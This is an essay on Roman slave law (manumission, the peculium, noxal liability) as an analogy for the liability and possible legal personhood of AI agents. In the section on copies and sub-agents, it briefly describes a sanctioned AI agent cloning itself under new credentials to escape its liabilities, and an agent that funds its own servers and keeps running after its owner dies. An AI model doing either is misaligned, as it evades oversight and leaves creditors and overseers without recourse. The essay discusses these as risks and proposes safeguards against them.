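# Roman manumission as an analogy for the legal status of AI systems

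## Slave status and the freeing of slaves in Roman law

Roman law treated slaves as property, but slaves ran shops, kept accounts and made contracts, and an owner could free a slave by a legal act called manumission. Legal scholars have used these rules to ask how an AI system, which is also property, might act in law without being a person, and whether it could later become one. Most of them draw on the peculium, which was property that a master owned but let a slave manage as if it were the slave's own. Far fewer draw on manumission. The two are separate legal devices, but they are easy to confuse because slaves often paid for their freedom out of the peculium.

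### Persons who were property

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights or duties in law. Today, both human beings and companies are legal persons. In *Back to (for) the Future*, an article on AI and the Roman law of slavery, Deibel (2021) describes legal personhood as a bundle of capacities to have rights and duties, act with legal effect, and face legal remedies. A Roman slave had some of these capacities but not others.

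The student textbook of Gaius, a jurist of the second century AD, survives almost whole. Its section on the law of persons opens by dividing all human beings into free people and slaves (*Gai Institutiones*, translated by Poste, 1904). The law of persons therefore includes slaves, but a slave is in the owner's power, and "the owner acquires everything acquired by the slave". According to *Freedom and Slavery in Roman Law*, the Latin word persona came to have two meanings, "a human being" and "full legal capacity", and a slave was a persona only in the first sense.

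In practice a slave could own nothing, and could neither sue nor be sued in the ordinary civil courts. By Gaius's day the owner's power had some limits. The emperor Antoninus Pius made killing one's own slave as punishable as killing somebody else's, and ordered intolerably cruel owners to sell their slaves. Schermaier (2023), in *The Position of Roman Slaves*, warns against reading the formula "objects without rights" as a description of how slaves lived, since the same status covered convicts condemned to slavery and the emperor's slaves, who were sometimes rich and influential. The surviving legal texts also heavily over-represent privileged slaves, because it was their business that ended in disputes.

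### How an owner freed a slave

A freed slave became a Roman citizen only if three conditions were met. The slave had to be at least thirty. The owner had to hold full civil-law ("quiritary") title rather than the weaker "bonitary" title, which depended on the protection of the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice. The owner also had to use one of three formal methods. If any condition failed, the slave normally became free with the lesser status of a Latin.

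Manumission by the rod (vindicta) was a staged lawsuit. Before the praetor, a third party touched the slave with a rod and claimed him as a free man, and the owner let the claim succeed. Gaius mentions owners freeing slaves this way in the street while the praetor was going to the bath or the theatre. In manumission by census, the censor added the slave's name to the roll of citizens he kept. An owner could also grant freedom by will, either directly or by instructing the heir to free the slave. Historians long thought wills were the usual method, because they let owners keep their slaves' labour for the rest of their own lives. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, finds too little evidence to say whether owners freed more slaves by will or during their lifetimes.

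An owner could free a slave informally, without a magistrate, by writing a letter, making a declaration in front of witnesses, or announcing the slave's freedom at a banquet. Slaves freed in these ways became Latins.

### The limits: numbers, ages and creditors

Two statutes of the emperor Augustus restricted manumission. The lex Fufia Caninia of 2 BC capped the number of slaves an owner could free by will. Someone with one or two slaves could free them all. An owner of three to ten could free half, of eleven to thirty a third, of thirty-one to a hundred a quarter, and of a hundred and one to five hundred a fifth. Nobody could free more than a hundred. Some testators evidently tried writing the names in a circle, so that nobody could tell which ones came after the quota, but then none of the slaves went free. A living owner could still free an entire household, presumably because the loss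 fell on him rather than on his heirs.

The lex Aelia Sentia of AD 4 set a minimum age of thirty for a slave to gain citizenship when freed and twenty for an owner to free a slave. *Manumission for Chimpanzees* (Tischler, Miller and colleagues, 2017) gives twenty-five for the owner, but Gaius and the Digest, the anthology of juristic writing that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, both have twenty. Younger slaves and owners could still use the rod if they first proved a good reason to a council, which at Rome consisted of five senators and five knights. Good reasons included a blood tie, an intended marriage, and the wish to employ the slave as a business agent. The Digest requires the agent to be at least eighteen (Scott's translation, 1932, *The Digest or Pandects, Book XL*). Roman law therefore made an express exception for owners who wanted a free person to act for them, even though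 slaves already did much of their owners' trading.

The same statute created a bottom tier of freed slaves. It consisted of those whose owners had punished them with branding or chains, and those convicted of a crime after examination under torture. When freed, they took the status of surrendered enemies. They could never become citizens or Latins, and they could not live within a hundred miles of Rome.

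Slaves were assets that creditors could seize, so the lex Aelia Sentia voided any manumission an owner made to defraud creditors. Under the Digest, a debtor could not free a slave pledged as security, however rich the debtor was. As an exception, an insolvent owner could free a slave by will and name that slave heir to the bankrupt estate, provided no other heir accepted it.

### Junian Latins

Before the lex Junia, probably of 17 BC, an informally freed slave legally remained a slave. The statute made such people Junian Latins, who were free but not Roman citizens. They could not make a will or receive property directly under anyone else's, although they could benefit from a trust. When a Junian Latin died, the whole estate went to the former master, as if the dead person had always been a slave.

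Junian Latins were meant to have ways to become citizens, and Gaius lists several. A Latin who married a citizen or another Latin before seven witnesses, and had a child who reached the age of one, could prove this to a magistrate and gain citizenship for the family. A Latin could also qualify by serving in the guards at Rome for six years, later reduced to three, or by building a ship that held 10,000 modii of grain (about 90,000 litres) and using it to bring grain to Rome for six years. A Latin worth 200,000 sesterces could qualify by spending at least half of it on a house in Rome, and under Trajan a miller could do so by grinding a hundred measures of wheat a day for three years. The former owner could also manumit the Latin again, this time formally. Koops points out that this last route left the freed person dependent on the former owner's goodwill and gave the owner another chance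 to demand payment. Nobody knows how many Junian Latins there were. Justinian abolished the status in 531.

### Freedom on a condition: the statuliber

A statuliber was a slave who would become free under a will once a condition was met or a date arrived. Koops reports that over 90 per cent of the Digest fragments on manumission involve a condition. The most common is payment of a price, with 190 fragments, and another 66 concern slaves who had to render accounts. These figures probably overstate how often owners set conditions, because lawyers write about hard cases, but they suggest that the jurists thought slaves normally gained freedom through a bargain.

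The Digest discusses in great detail a will that frees Stichus, the jurists' stock name for a slave, if he pays the heir ten aurei (gold coins). Until the heir accepts the estate, a sale could destroy Stichus's hope of freedom. After that, Stichus is still a slave and the heir's property, but the heir can no longer cancel the promise.

If Stichus hands over the ten aurei, he is free at once, whether or not the heir consents. If the heir refuses the money, Stichus is also free, since the failure is the heir's fault. He may pay from his peculium, even though it legally belongs to the heir. Money stolen from the heir does not count, because handing it over only returns it. If he pays five aurei, he remains a slave, and ownership of the five is unsettled until he pays the rest. If the heir then sells him, Stichus owes the remaining five to the buyer and becomes free when he pays. If the seller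 tells the buyer that the price of freedom is twenty, Stichus still owes the same amount, and the buyer can sue the seller. If the heir sells him without his peculium, in Scott's text he becomes free when he tries to pay from it and cannot.

The accounting condition had a practical purpose. In a surviving will from AD 142, the cavalryman Antonius Silvanus freed his slave Cronion on condition that Cronion had handled everything properly and passed it to the heir. Koops compares this to winding up a partnership, since Cronion probably knew the accounts better than the heirs did and the prospect of freedom gave him a reason to report them truthfully. This seems a better reading than an earlier scholar's view that freedom was a reward for faithful service, because the clause closely matches standard accounting clauses in the Digest.

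### What the former master kept

A freed slave acquired a patron, normally the former master, who kept certain rights. The freed person owed the patron respect, and so could not bring certain lawsuits against the patron. The patron could also claim services, counted in days of work, but only if the freed person had promised them and had not paid for freedom. The most valuable right was a share in the freed person's estate. The extent of these rights depended on how the slave had become free, as this simplified version of Koops's overview shows.

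| Route to freedom | Services | Inheritance claim | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed in the owner's lifetime, without payment | Yes, if promised | Yes | Yes |
| Freed in the owner's lifetime, for a price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bought by a nominee with the slave's own money, then freed | No | No | No |
| Freed directly by will | No | Yes | Limited |

In a nominee purchase, a third party bought a slave with the slave's own money and was meant to free him, although in law a slave could not own money. The jurist Ulpian admitted the difficulty and recommended closing one's eyes to it. From the 160s, a slave bought this way could go to court to demand his freedom from the nominee, but he could be sentenced to the mines if the claim failed.

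The patron's inheritance claim was hard to avoid. If a freedman who was a citizen left everything to an outsider, the patron took half. If the estate reached 100,000 sesterces, the patron took half where there was one child, a third where there were two, and nothing where there were three. Freedom was also slightly less permanent than Tischler and colleagues suggest. A master generally could not return a freed slave to slavery, as they write, but later emperors allowed it as a punishment for serious ingratitude towards the patron.

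### Debts and wrongs from before freedom

A slave freed during the owner's lifetime kept the peculium unless the owner held it back, while a slave freed by will lost it unless the will granted it. Koops thinks the difference mattered little in practice, because the parties would have bargained over the fund anyway. Disputes still arose, including one considered by the jurist Alfenus, in which a slave had paid his master for freedom but the master died before freeing him, leaving him both his freedom and his peculium by will. Alfenus held that the slave could not recover the payment if the master had entered it in his accounts as his own money. If the master had set it aside as the slave's payment, it still belonged to the peculium and the heirs had to return it.

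A creditor could sue a master on a slave's contract through the actio de peculio, but only up to the value of the peculium. The praetor's edict kept this action open against the former master for one year after manumission (Digest 15.2). The freed slave was not liable in court on the old contract but still had a natural obligation, which Deibel explains as a debt that no court would enforce but that the payer could not reclaim once paid. A freed slave could therefore leave with the peculium while the former master's heir faced the creditors. The jurists solved this problem by letting the heir withhold a bequeathed peculium until the freed slave gave security against the creditors' claims (Digest 33.8.18).

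If a slave committed a wrong such as theft or damage to property, the owner had to either pay the ordinary damages or hand the slave over to the victim. Buckland describes this rule, called noxal liability, in the chapter *Delicts by Slaves* of *The Roman Law of Slavery* (1908). The claim followed the slave, so if the owner sold the slave, the victim sued the buyer, and if the owner freed the slave, the victim sued the freed person, who had to pay like anyone else.

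Part of the reason is historical. Liability attached to the body that had done the harm, and ownership only determined who had to answer for it. *The Digest or Pandects, Book IX* (Scott, 1932) records that the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code, had the same pay-or-surrender rule for four-footed animals, though no animal ever became a defendant. The other part, according to Deibel, is that the Romans thought slaves, unlike young children, could tell lawful conduct from unlawful, so a slave was already responsible before manumission, which only removed the bar to suing. Even a statuliber, a slave granted freedom by will on a condition, could be handed over to a victim and could still become free while in the victim's ownership.

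### Later slave law

European colonial powers drew on Roman law when they wrote slave codes. Schermaier cautions, however, that they used the Roman texts to settle problems of their own time, and that Roman slavery, unlike transatlantic slavery, had no racist basis.

Spanish America developed a system of self-purchase by instalments called coartación, best known from Cuba. A slave made a down payment, which fixed the total price of freedom, and paid off the rest over time. Cuba's slave regulations of 1842 obliged an owner to agree if the slave offered at least fifty pesos, and nobody could afterwards sell the slave for more than the fixed price. A buyer took the slave on those terms, much as the buyer of a statuliber did. Unlike a Roman slave, who needed an owner willing to make the bargain, a Cuban slave with fifty pesos could compel the owner to accept it.

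In the United States before 1865, the law mostly moved towards restricting manumission. Tischler and colleagues collect decisions in which judges treated the power to manumit as part of ownership, available to any owner unless a statute took it away. Legislatures increasingly limited this power. Virginia allowed owners to free slaves by deed or will from 1782, but from 1806 it required newly freed people to leave the state within twelve months. From 1820, South Carolina required an act of the legislature for each manumission. Louisiana at first borrowed the Roman rule that a slave had to be thirty to be freed and also required four years of good conduct, then banned manumission outright in 1857.

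The effects of freedom differed too. A Virginia court wrote in 1827 that a freed woman became "a new creature", as if born free, which no Roman jurist would have written of someone with a patron. Yet Georgia's highest court held in 1853 that manumission gave only freedom, not citizenship. Tischler and colleagues, who gathered these cases, argue that the owner's common-law power to manumit still exists, and that a chimpanzee's owner could use it to make the animal a legal person.

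## The peculium and its proposed use for AI agents

Under Rome's older civil law, a slave's contract benefited the master without binding him. If a slave bought grain on credit, the master owned the grain, but the seller could not sue him for the price, because a contract bound only the people who had made it. The seller could not sue the slave either. Heine and Quintavalla (2023) argue in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* that this gap began to matter after the second century BC, when conquest had filled Roman households with slaves and owners started using them as business managers. Outsiders were reluctant to deal with another man's slave when nothing obliged the master to honour the bargain.

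The praetors responded by gradually giving outsiders a set of legal actions against the master, with each new action adding to the existing ones. The peculium is the best-known part of the system, and most writers on AI have borrowed only that.

### Six ways to sue a master

Heine and Quintavalla count six actions. Three made the master liable for the whole debt, and three had a limit.

| Action | When a creditor could use it | Limit on the master's liability |
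|---|---|---|
| Actio exercitoria | The master had put the slave in charge of a ship | None |
| Actio institoria | The master had put the slave in charge of a shop or other business | None |
| Actio quod iussu | The master had ordered the transaction, or ratified it later | None |
| Actio de peculio | The slave had a peculium | The peculium, minus the master's own claims |
| Actio de in rem verso | The master had gained from the contract | The gain |
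| Actio tributoria | The master knew the slave was trading with goods from the peculium | The trading stock, which the master shared with the other creditors |

The first three depended on the master's authority. A master who appointed someone to run a ship or a shop was fully liable for the range of contracts the appointment covered, but not for others. This was especially useful to suppliers in distant ports, who could not ask the shipowner whether the captain was allowed to buy rope on credit. An order usually covered a single transaction, and the master had to give it before witnesses, by letter, on oath or through a messenger.

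A creditor who used the actio de peculio did not have to show that the master had approved the contract. In Scott's translation of the Digest, the master was liable even if he had forbidden people to deal with the slave. However, the slave had to be acting on the fund's business, so if he guaranteed somebody else's debt as a favour, the creditor had no claim on the peculium.

The actio de in rem verso let a creditor recover from the master any money that had been used for the master's benefit. If a slave borrowed ten gold coins, paid five to one of the master's creditors and wasted the rest, the master owed the first five in full and the other five only up to the value of the peculium.

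### Sharing out the fund

Suppose a slave's peculium is worth 10,000 sesterces, all of it trading stock, and he owes his master 3,000 and outside suppliers 12,000. Under the actio de peculio, the master deducts his 3,000 first, which leaves 7,000 for the suppliers. The jurists justified this by presuming that the master had acted first and already collected his debt.

The supplier who first obtained a judgment had priority over the other suppliers. If the slave owed one supplier 7,000 and another 5,000, and the one owed 7,000 won judgment first, that supplier took the whole 7,000 and the other got nothing.

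Under the actio tributoria, a master who knew about the trade and did not object lost his priority over the other creditors. In this example, the debts total 15,000 and the stock is worth 10,000, so everyone recovers two-thirds of what the slave owes them. The master gets 2,000 and the two suppliers share 8,000, receiving about 4,667 and 3,333. The action reached only the trading stock, so a creditor might still prefer the actio de peculio if most of the peculium was land.

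The difference grows as the master lends more. If the slave owed him 10,000, the suppliers would get nothing under the actio de peculio but about 5,455 under the actio tributoria. A modern version of the fund would need a rule on how the owner's own claims rank. Without one, an owner could finance an AI agent (an AI system that acts, for example by making contracts, with little human direction) by lending it money or billing it for computing time, and then rank ahead of everyone who had traded with it.

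### Katz's register of agents

Katz (2008), an English technology lawyer, applied the peculium to software such as share-trading programs and eBay bidding tools in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*. He thought a single exchange could operate without new law, because its members could sign a framework agreement settling who was liable for each agent's trades. But such an agreement covers only those who have joined it, and he wanted agents to be able to deal with strangers.

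Katz's scheme would give each registered agent an identity that others could authenticate online. A public record would show who owned the agent, how large its fund was, and its contingent liabilities, meaning the sums it might still have to pay on existing deals. A financial institution would back the fund, and the owner would be liable only up to the fund's value. Registration would be voluntary, but the owner of an unregistered agent would probably be strictly liable for everything it did. Katz would also remove the limit in cases of fraud, and where an agent supplied dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

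Katz admits that contingent liabilities are the hardest item to record, because the register would have to change with every transaction. The parties would agree a maximum exposure for each deal, which would tie up part of the fund until the claim period ended or both sides confirmed they were satisfied. If an agent had a fund of 10,000 and two open deals with maximum exposures of 4,000 and 3,000, the next trader could see that only 3,000 was free. This would correct a defect in the actio de peculio, under which a supplier could lose everything to a faster creditor.

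The backing institution would at first require a deposit equal to the whole fund. As it learned how risky the agent was, it would let the owner replace part of the deposit with insurance that carried an annual fee. Katz combined Giovanni Sartor's deposit model with Curtis Karnow's insurance model.

Abatino and colleagues observe in *Early elements of the corporate form* that the peculium produced limited liability by extending the master's liability. Before the praetors intervened, he owed nothing on his slave's contracts, and afterwards he owed up to the value of the fund. Katz's scheme would instead reduce the liability of an owner who would probably otherwise be liable for everything. Creditors could no longer claim more than the fund, but they could check how much it held. That exchange would benefit them only if the fund were large enough.

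### Pagallo's digital peculium

Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin, replied to Katz that the analogy was useful for thinking about liability for the behaviour of others, but complained that robotics experts made Roman law look much simpler than it was. In his book *The Laws of Robots* (2013) he developed the idea of a digital peculium, a fund or insurance cover tied to an AI agent and used to pay claims by people who deal with the agent.

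In one of the book's two versions of this idea, creditors sue the owner, and the fund caps what the owner has to pay. This is close to the actio de peculio and requires no change in the robot's legal status. Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, likewise argues that a robot could have a digital peculium without being a person, and calls the peculium a "chrysalis" institution for supervising robots until they become truly autonomous.

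In the other version, only the robot is liable, so creditors have no claim against the owner. The Roman action offers no precedent for this, because the defendant was the master. A robot liable for its own debts must at least be able to be sued, which is one of the capacities of a legal person. Pagallo (2018) rejects full personhood for robots in the foreseeable future but is open to new forms of liability in contract and business law.

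Both versions suit contracts better than accidents. A supplier can check an agent's fund before dealing with it, and can ask for security or walk away. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no such opportunity, and if the cap applied, the victim's compensation would depend on how much the owner had chosen to put in the fund.

Under Roman law, the victim of an accident or other wrong usually had a noxal claim rather than a claim against the peculium, so the size of the fund did not affect the claim. When a slave stole, the jurists allowed the actio de peculio only for the amount by which the master had profited.

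The two kinds of claim could still compete for the same money. A master who paid noxal damages could deduct them from the peculium, which left less for the slave's trading partners. If accident victims could claim on a digital peculium, one serious injury might use up the money that an agent's suppliers were relying on. Heine and Quintavalla suggest adding liability insurance to cover harm outside contracts, which seems better than making both groups rely on the fund.

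### The case for several remedies

Heine and Quintavalla think the attention to the peculium has obscured the rest of the Roman system. The praetors never settled on one best rule, and a creditor could use whichever action fitted the facts. Heine and Quintavalla want AI law to work similarly, with different liability rules for different uses and room to add more as the technology changes.

An owner would be fully liable for contracts the AI system made within the tasks the owner used it for, as a master was for those of a shop manager he had appointed. Outside those tasks, liability might pass to the producer or programmer. A capped fund would suit agents that make contracts nobody had foreseen. Where a person and an AI system work together so closely that nobody can tell which of them caused a breach, a rule like the actio de in rem verso would make the owner pay because the owner had benefited.

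The appointment rule is the most important of these for judging a digital peculium. A company that deploys an agent to order its office supplies has assigned it a task, much as a Roman master appointed a slave to run a shop. A master who did so could not limit his liability to the peculium. A liability cap that covered every contract an AI agent made would therefore be more generous to owners than Roman law was. The difference would affect many commercial agents, because they are assigned tasks in this way.

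Their use of the actio tributoria is less convincing. They would apply it to algorithmic collusion, in which pricing systems learn to keep prices high without any human agreement. The owners of the colluding systems would pay into a pool, and a court would divide it among the victims. But the Roman action divided trading stock between a master and people who had given his slave credit, and overcharged airline passengers haven't given anyone credit. The action also required the master to know about the trade, and it is hard to prove that owners knew about collusion their systems learned by themselves.

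Historians disagree about the order in which the praetors created the six actions. Most think unlimited liability came first, while Luuk de Ligt has argued that the limited actions were an intermediate stage. Heine and Quintavalla accept that the evidence cannot settle this. They conclude that lawmakers who start from owners' interests will begin with limited liability and those who start from outsiders' interests will begin with full liability, but that either group can add the other kind later. They consider limited liability a reasonable starting point for AI because it would let owners experiment without risking immediate bankruptcy.

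### Empty funds and small funds

In a footnote, Katz asks what stopped a master from taking back the peculium between the start of a lawsuit and the judgment. The Digest largely answers this. A master could withdraw the fund whenever he liked, and the judge counted its value at the time of judgment. But if the master had withdrawn money to defeat creditors, before or after the suit began, the judge treated it as still there. The same rule applied if he transferred the fund to someone else because he expected a claim. Paying a genuine creditor was not fraud, even if it left less for the others.

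This protection depended on proving the master's bad intent, and the master controlled the accounts. An escrow account, in which a third party holds the money, would largely remove the need to prove intent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares the digital peculium to such an account and suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. The escrow holder would have to refuse withdrawals while claims were still possible, so it would need something like Katz's record of contingent liabilities.

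A fund can also be too small from the start. The jurists traced the word peculium to a "trifling sum", and a slave could trade with a fund that his debts to the master had already exhausted. An unpaid creditor could sue again if the fund later grew. If the master had ordered the contract, the creditor could bring the actio quod iussu instead, but not after suing on the peculium unless he had been deceived. A modern law could set a minimum fund, but the obligations of an agent that makes thousands of contracts a day could soon exceed any fixed amount. Katz's limit on exposure for each deal is more useful, provided the register stops the agent from promising the same money twice.

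The slave also had his own reason to look after the peculium, since he might hope to buy his freedom with it. Katz doubts that such incentives can carry over to software agents, and Heine and Quintavalla say they would be useless for AI systems themselves. The owner and the insurer would therefore have to take the care that a slave might have taken for his own sake.

### Copies and sub-agents

A Roman slave had only one body and a publicly known status, whereas an AI agent can copy itself. Leibo and colleagues describe how a sanctioned agent could clone itself, obtain new credentials and carry on. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which lets its owners continue a business while leaving its liabilities behind. The agent's creditors would be left with only whatever remained in the old identity's fund.

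Copying would weaken noxal surrender as well. Katz speculates that someone harmed by a robot might have a right to take ownership of it. Giving up an expensive machine could be a significant loss, but an owner who hands over one copy of a program and keeps another loses very little.

As a remedy, Leibo and colleagues propose making new identities harder and more expensive to obtain. Registrars could verify who operates an agent, require a deposit that the operator forfeits if the agent breaks the rules, and record which agent created which. A new agent from a sanctioned operator might start on probation. The companies that supply the underlying models could refuse service to agents without valid credentials.

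That last check assumes that a few identifiable companies control access to the models. But people can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no supplier can cut off their access. Registration would still help somewhat, because honest traders could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but it would not stop fraud against people who failed to check the register.

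Roman law offers a close model for AI agents that create other agents. A slave's peculium could include other slaves, and these sub-slaves could have funds of their own. The main slave's fund included theirs, and a creditor who had sued over a sub-slave's fund could also sue over the main slave's. A modern law could likewise make an agent's fund available to pay the debts of every sub-agent it creates, so that splitting a task among a hundred agents would not limit creditors to the small fund of a single sub-agent.

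*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a case that such a rule would not fully solve. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several sub-agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's instruction was too general to make the user clearly responsible. A fund meant for contracts would not help, because the copyright owners never agreed to deal with any of them. Mukherjee and Chang would instead trace the fault back to developers, deployers and users, using evidence of how each system pursued its goals, predicted outcomes and guarded against harm.

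### Would a company or insurance do the same work?

An owner who wants limited liability can already set up a company, give it some capital and have an AI agent trade in its name. Katz argues that a separate legal device would be simpler. It would have a single owner, no rules on corporate governance, and no separate accounts, because the agent's income and spending would count as the owner's.

Separate accounts, however, help creditors see which assets belong to the business. Hansmann and colleagues, in *Incomplete Organizations*, conclude that a slave-run business was not a true legal entity, because its creditors had no first claim on its assets. Abatino and colleagues disagree, and find that such businesses had all the distinctive features of a modern corporation, including the protection of business assets from the owner's other creditors. The deduction rule favours the first view. A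 master who could take his 3,000 before any supplier was paid had not separated the business from himself, and even the actio tributoria only let the suppliers rank equally with him.

The limits of the peculium may have affected how far slave-run businesses could grow. In *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses*, Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci studied slaves with several owners and found evidence mainly of small and medium-sized businesses, which they attribute partly to difficulty in getting credit. Andreas Fleckner, in an abstract posted on Legal History Blog (*Fleckner on Roman Business Associations*, 2014), blames unstable Roman business forms, which made it hard to commit capital for the long term. The law was probably not the only cause, since Hansmann and his colleagues also point to the aristocracy's contempt for commerce and the emperors' suspicion of strong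 private organisations.

A digital peculium could avoid these weaknesses by locking in the money and paying the owner last, but it would then effectively be a small company. Its main advantage would be a public link between the fund and one identifiable agent, which a company's register entry does not normally provide.

Compulsory insurance would do more than a peculium for accident victims, who need cover that does not depend on the fund an owner chooses to provide. Katz compares his register to the British vehicle register and its records of each car's insurance, but insuring a car does not cap the driver's liability. AI law could likewise require insurance without capping liability or creating a peculium. The case for a fund is stronger for contracts, at least while an agent is new and insurers have no record from which to price its risks.

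All of these arrangements need someone to provide the money. Leibo and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Roman law dealt with a brief version of this problem. If a master died and no heir had yet accepted the estate, a slave belonging to the estate could still make contracts, and the creditor could bring the actio de peculio. The jurists could allow this because they expected an heir to accept the estate eventually. An AI agent, however, might keep trading for years with nobody to inherit it.

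## From dependent agent to legal person

A slave with a peculium remained a slave unless he was manumitted. Writers on AI rarely discuss manumission by name. They ask instead whether the law should start treating an AI agent as a legal person, which would be a similar change of status.

### Five explanations of a machine's contract

Chopra and White's *Artificial Agents* (2004) approaches this question through online contracts. A shopping website can make a sale before its operator knows about it. But contract law requires two parties who agree on terms and intend to be legally bound. The program cannot be a party because it is not a legal person, and the operator may not know the terms.

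Chopra and White compared five solutions, which would give different results if, for example, a seller's program malfunctioned and sold a £5,000 camera for £5.

| Solution | Why the program's contracts bind the operator | Result for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | Whatever the program does counts as the operator's own act | The operator must honour the sale, but may recover the loss from the program's designer |
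| Unilateral offer | The operator has offered to honour contracts that anyone makes through the program | The operator can refuse, because no reasonable buyer would think it accepted that price |
| Objective intention | Running the program looks like agreement to a reasonable outsider | The same |
| Legal agent without personhood | The operator has authorised the program to make contracts of this kind | The operator can refuse if the sale exceeded the program's actual and apparent authority, and the buyer cannot sue the program |
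| Legal person | The same | The operator can refuse on the same ground, but the buyer can sue the program |

Most proposed legislation at the time treated programs as tools. The legal scholar Ian Kerr doubted that the second and third solutions would work for programs that set terms on their own. Chopra and White replied that a good employee makes decisions the employer knows nothing about and still stays within predictable limits. They thought the two solutions would fail only when a program behaved erratically.

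Chopra and White discuss Roman slaves under the fourth solution, which they also call the "agent as slave" solution. One objection to it is that a program cannot act as a legal agent because it is not a person. They answer that Roman slaves were not persons either, yet could make contracts for their masters. The example meets the objection, but slaves' contracts bound their masters only because the praetors had created new legal actions. A legal system can therefore let a non-person bind a principal, but it may need new remedies to do so.

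Chopra and White's 2004 paper also gives outsiders less protection than Roman law did. It adopts the slave's ability to bind a master but not the peculium, a fund that a Roman creditor could claim against even if the master had forbidden the contract. Under the paper's proposal, a buyer who deals with a program acting outside its authority has no claim against the operator or the program, and can at most pursue the designer under product liability law.

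They rejected the fifth solution as a way of explaining contracts. Its main advantage is that the buyer could sue the program for exceeding its authority, but they thought people seldom relied on that kind of claim. It was also unclear where a program would get the money to pay a judgment, although they suggested it might earn some by working. Many copies of a program working together might also count as one entity or as several, so a court would not know whom it was dealing with.

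They expected the tool approach to survive for some time because it was convenient. As agents became more sophisticated, they wrote, "a slave analysis, and then an analysis involving personhood, might be embraced". This was a tentative forecast about legal reasoning, and they did not describe any act by which an owner would free a program.

### Personhood as a decision

In the second half of the paper, Chopra and White consider what might eventually lead a legal system to recognise artificial agents as persons. They give weight to an agent's ability to hold and pay money, and to whether it changes its behaviour under threat of punishment. But they find exceptions to every test. Infants and companies are legal persons, although infants have little moral sense and companies can act only through people. Dogs respond to punishment but are not legal persons. The law has also granted personhood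 to ships and temples while denying it to conscious human beings, including slaves.

If no single ability settles whether something is a legal person, somebody has to decide, and Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), treat personhood as something we decide rather than discover. They also distinguish dependent legal persons, such as companies and young children, who must act through others, from independent ones, such as competent adults, who can act for themselves.

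A Roman slave was neither a dependent nor an independent legal person. He could act but had almost no rights, unlike a company, which has rights but cannot act without human help. Today's AI agents are in the slave's position. Making one a dependent person would give it rights that humans would exercise on its behalf, but would do little to recognise what it can already do. Manumission allowed a freedman to own property and make contracts in his own name, although his former master might keep a patron's claims on him. Its closest counterpart in Chopra and White's scheme is therefore independent personhood, which is harder to justify for an AI than dependent personhood.

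Pagallo asked why anyone should emancipate robots. In *The Laws of Robots* he accepted that a robot could act as a business agent without being a person, and he placed independent personhood under the heading "Sci-Fi". One reason was that Roman slaves had been partly accountable in business without being persons, so a legal system could deal with robots' contracts without freeing the robots. The heading implies a second reason, that a machine able to live as an independent legal person belonged to fiction.

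His view of what machines could do dates from 2013, before companies built AI agents on large language models, so it needs fresh evidence. But his point about contracts does not depend on the technology. A more capable agent may make more valuable contracts, but its owner can still answer for them.

Katz wrote in 2008 that software agents, unlike slaves, cannot be set free. A freed slave could walk out of the master's house, but a program needs a computer, and whoever controls the computer can switch the program off. An agent that earned enough to rent its own servers would be less dependent on its former owner, but it could not be sure of keeping them without a legal right to its money.

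### A deed of manumission for a chimpanzee

The clearest modern proposal to use manumission itself concerns animals. Tischler and colleagues supply a model deed for the owner of a chimpanzee named Tommy, declaring that Tommy "is and shall remain a legal person". The owner signs it before a notary, identifies Tommy by microchip and photographs, and sends copies to the police, the local animal service and other bodies. An owner could also free a chimpanzee by will or through a trust.

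Tommy would own himself and have the capacity to hold legal rights, though not necessarily citizenship. The deed would be irrevocable. The former owner might still have to pay for Tommy's care, as courts in Pennsylvania and Connecticut made former masters support freed slaves who could not support themselves. This reverses the Roman relationship, in which the patron might claim services from the freed slave.

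Tischler and colleagues begin their case for the deed with the owner's common-law power to manumit. They find no statute that forbids owners from freeing chimpanzees, and the statutes that once limited the power to manumit lost their effect when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. They add that courts kept using the word "manumission" into the twentieth century for children released from parental control.

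The child cases are weak support because a father who manumitted his son gave up his claim to the boy's wages, but the son was already a legal person. Giving up ownership of an animal may leave it without an owner but still without rights. A private declaration was not enough under Roman law either, since informally freed slaves legally remained slaves until a statute made them Junian Latins. A court would have to accept that an owner can create a new kind of person by deed, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) reports that courts hearing animal cases have repeatedly said that such questions belong to legislatures.

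The argument would be harder still to extend to AI. Tischler and colleagues describe manumission as a power over living property and defend it for animals with complex minds. A microchip can identify the chimpanzee being freed, but an AI company may run thousands of copies of the same model, so a deed would have to specify whether it freed one running copy, all of them, or the underlying model. It would also have to specify what happened to the owner's copyright.

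### Recent proposals for limited status

Some recent proposals treat personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties, so that a legislature could grant some and withhold others. Roman law did something similar when it gave Junian Latins freedom without the power to make a will.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a structure of two companies. An AI system runs the daily business of an operating company, which can own assets and make contracts. A holding company, controlled by a human, owns and directs the operating company and can veto its decisions or shut it down. A pilot using Cypriot companies is under development.

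Leibo and colleagues propose bundles of rights and obligations that vary with an agent's role, and distinguish chartered, flexible and temporary autonomous entities. The table compares both proposals with manumission.

| Question | Roman manumission | Brensing | Leibo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the status? | The owner, in a form the law recognises | People who set up the two companies | Public authorities, with registrars checking who operates the agent |
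| On what condition? | Rules on age and ownership, and often a payment or an account of the slave's dealings | The AI shows enough independence, and the company's articles restrict what it may do | Verified identity, with registered capital or insurance |
| What rights follow? | Freedom and the ability to own property and make contracts, sometimes with citizenship | The company can own property and make contracts, but the AI itself gains no rights | A selection suited to the agent's role |
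| Who stays liable? | The freed person, with the former master open to claims on the peculium for a year | The operating company, with the holding company ultimately responsible | The agent's capital or insurer, with the operator's deposit also at risk |
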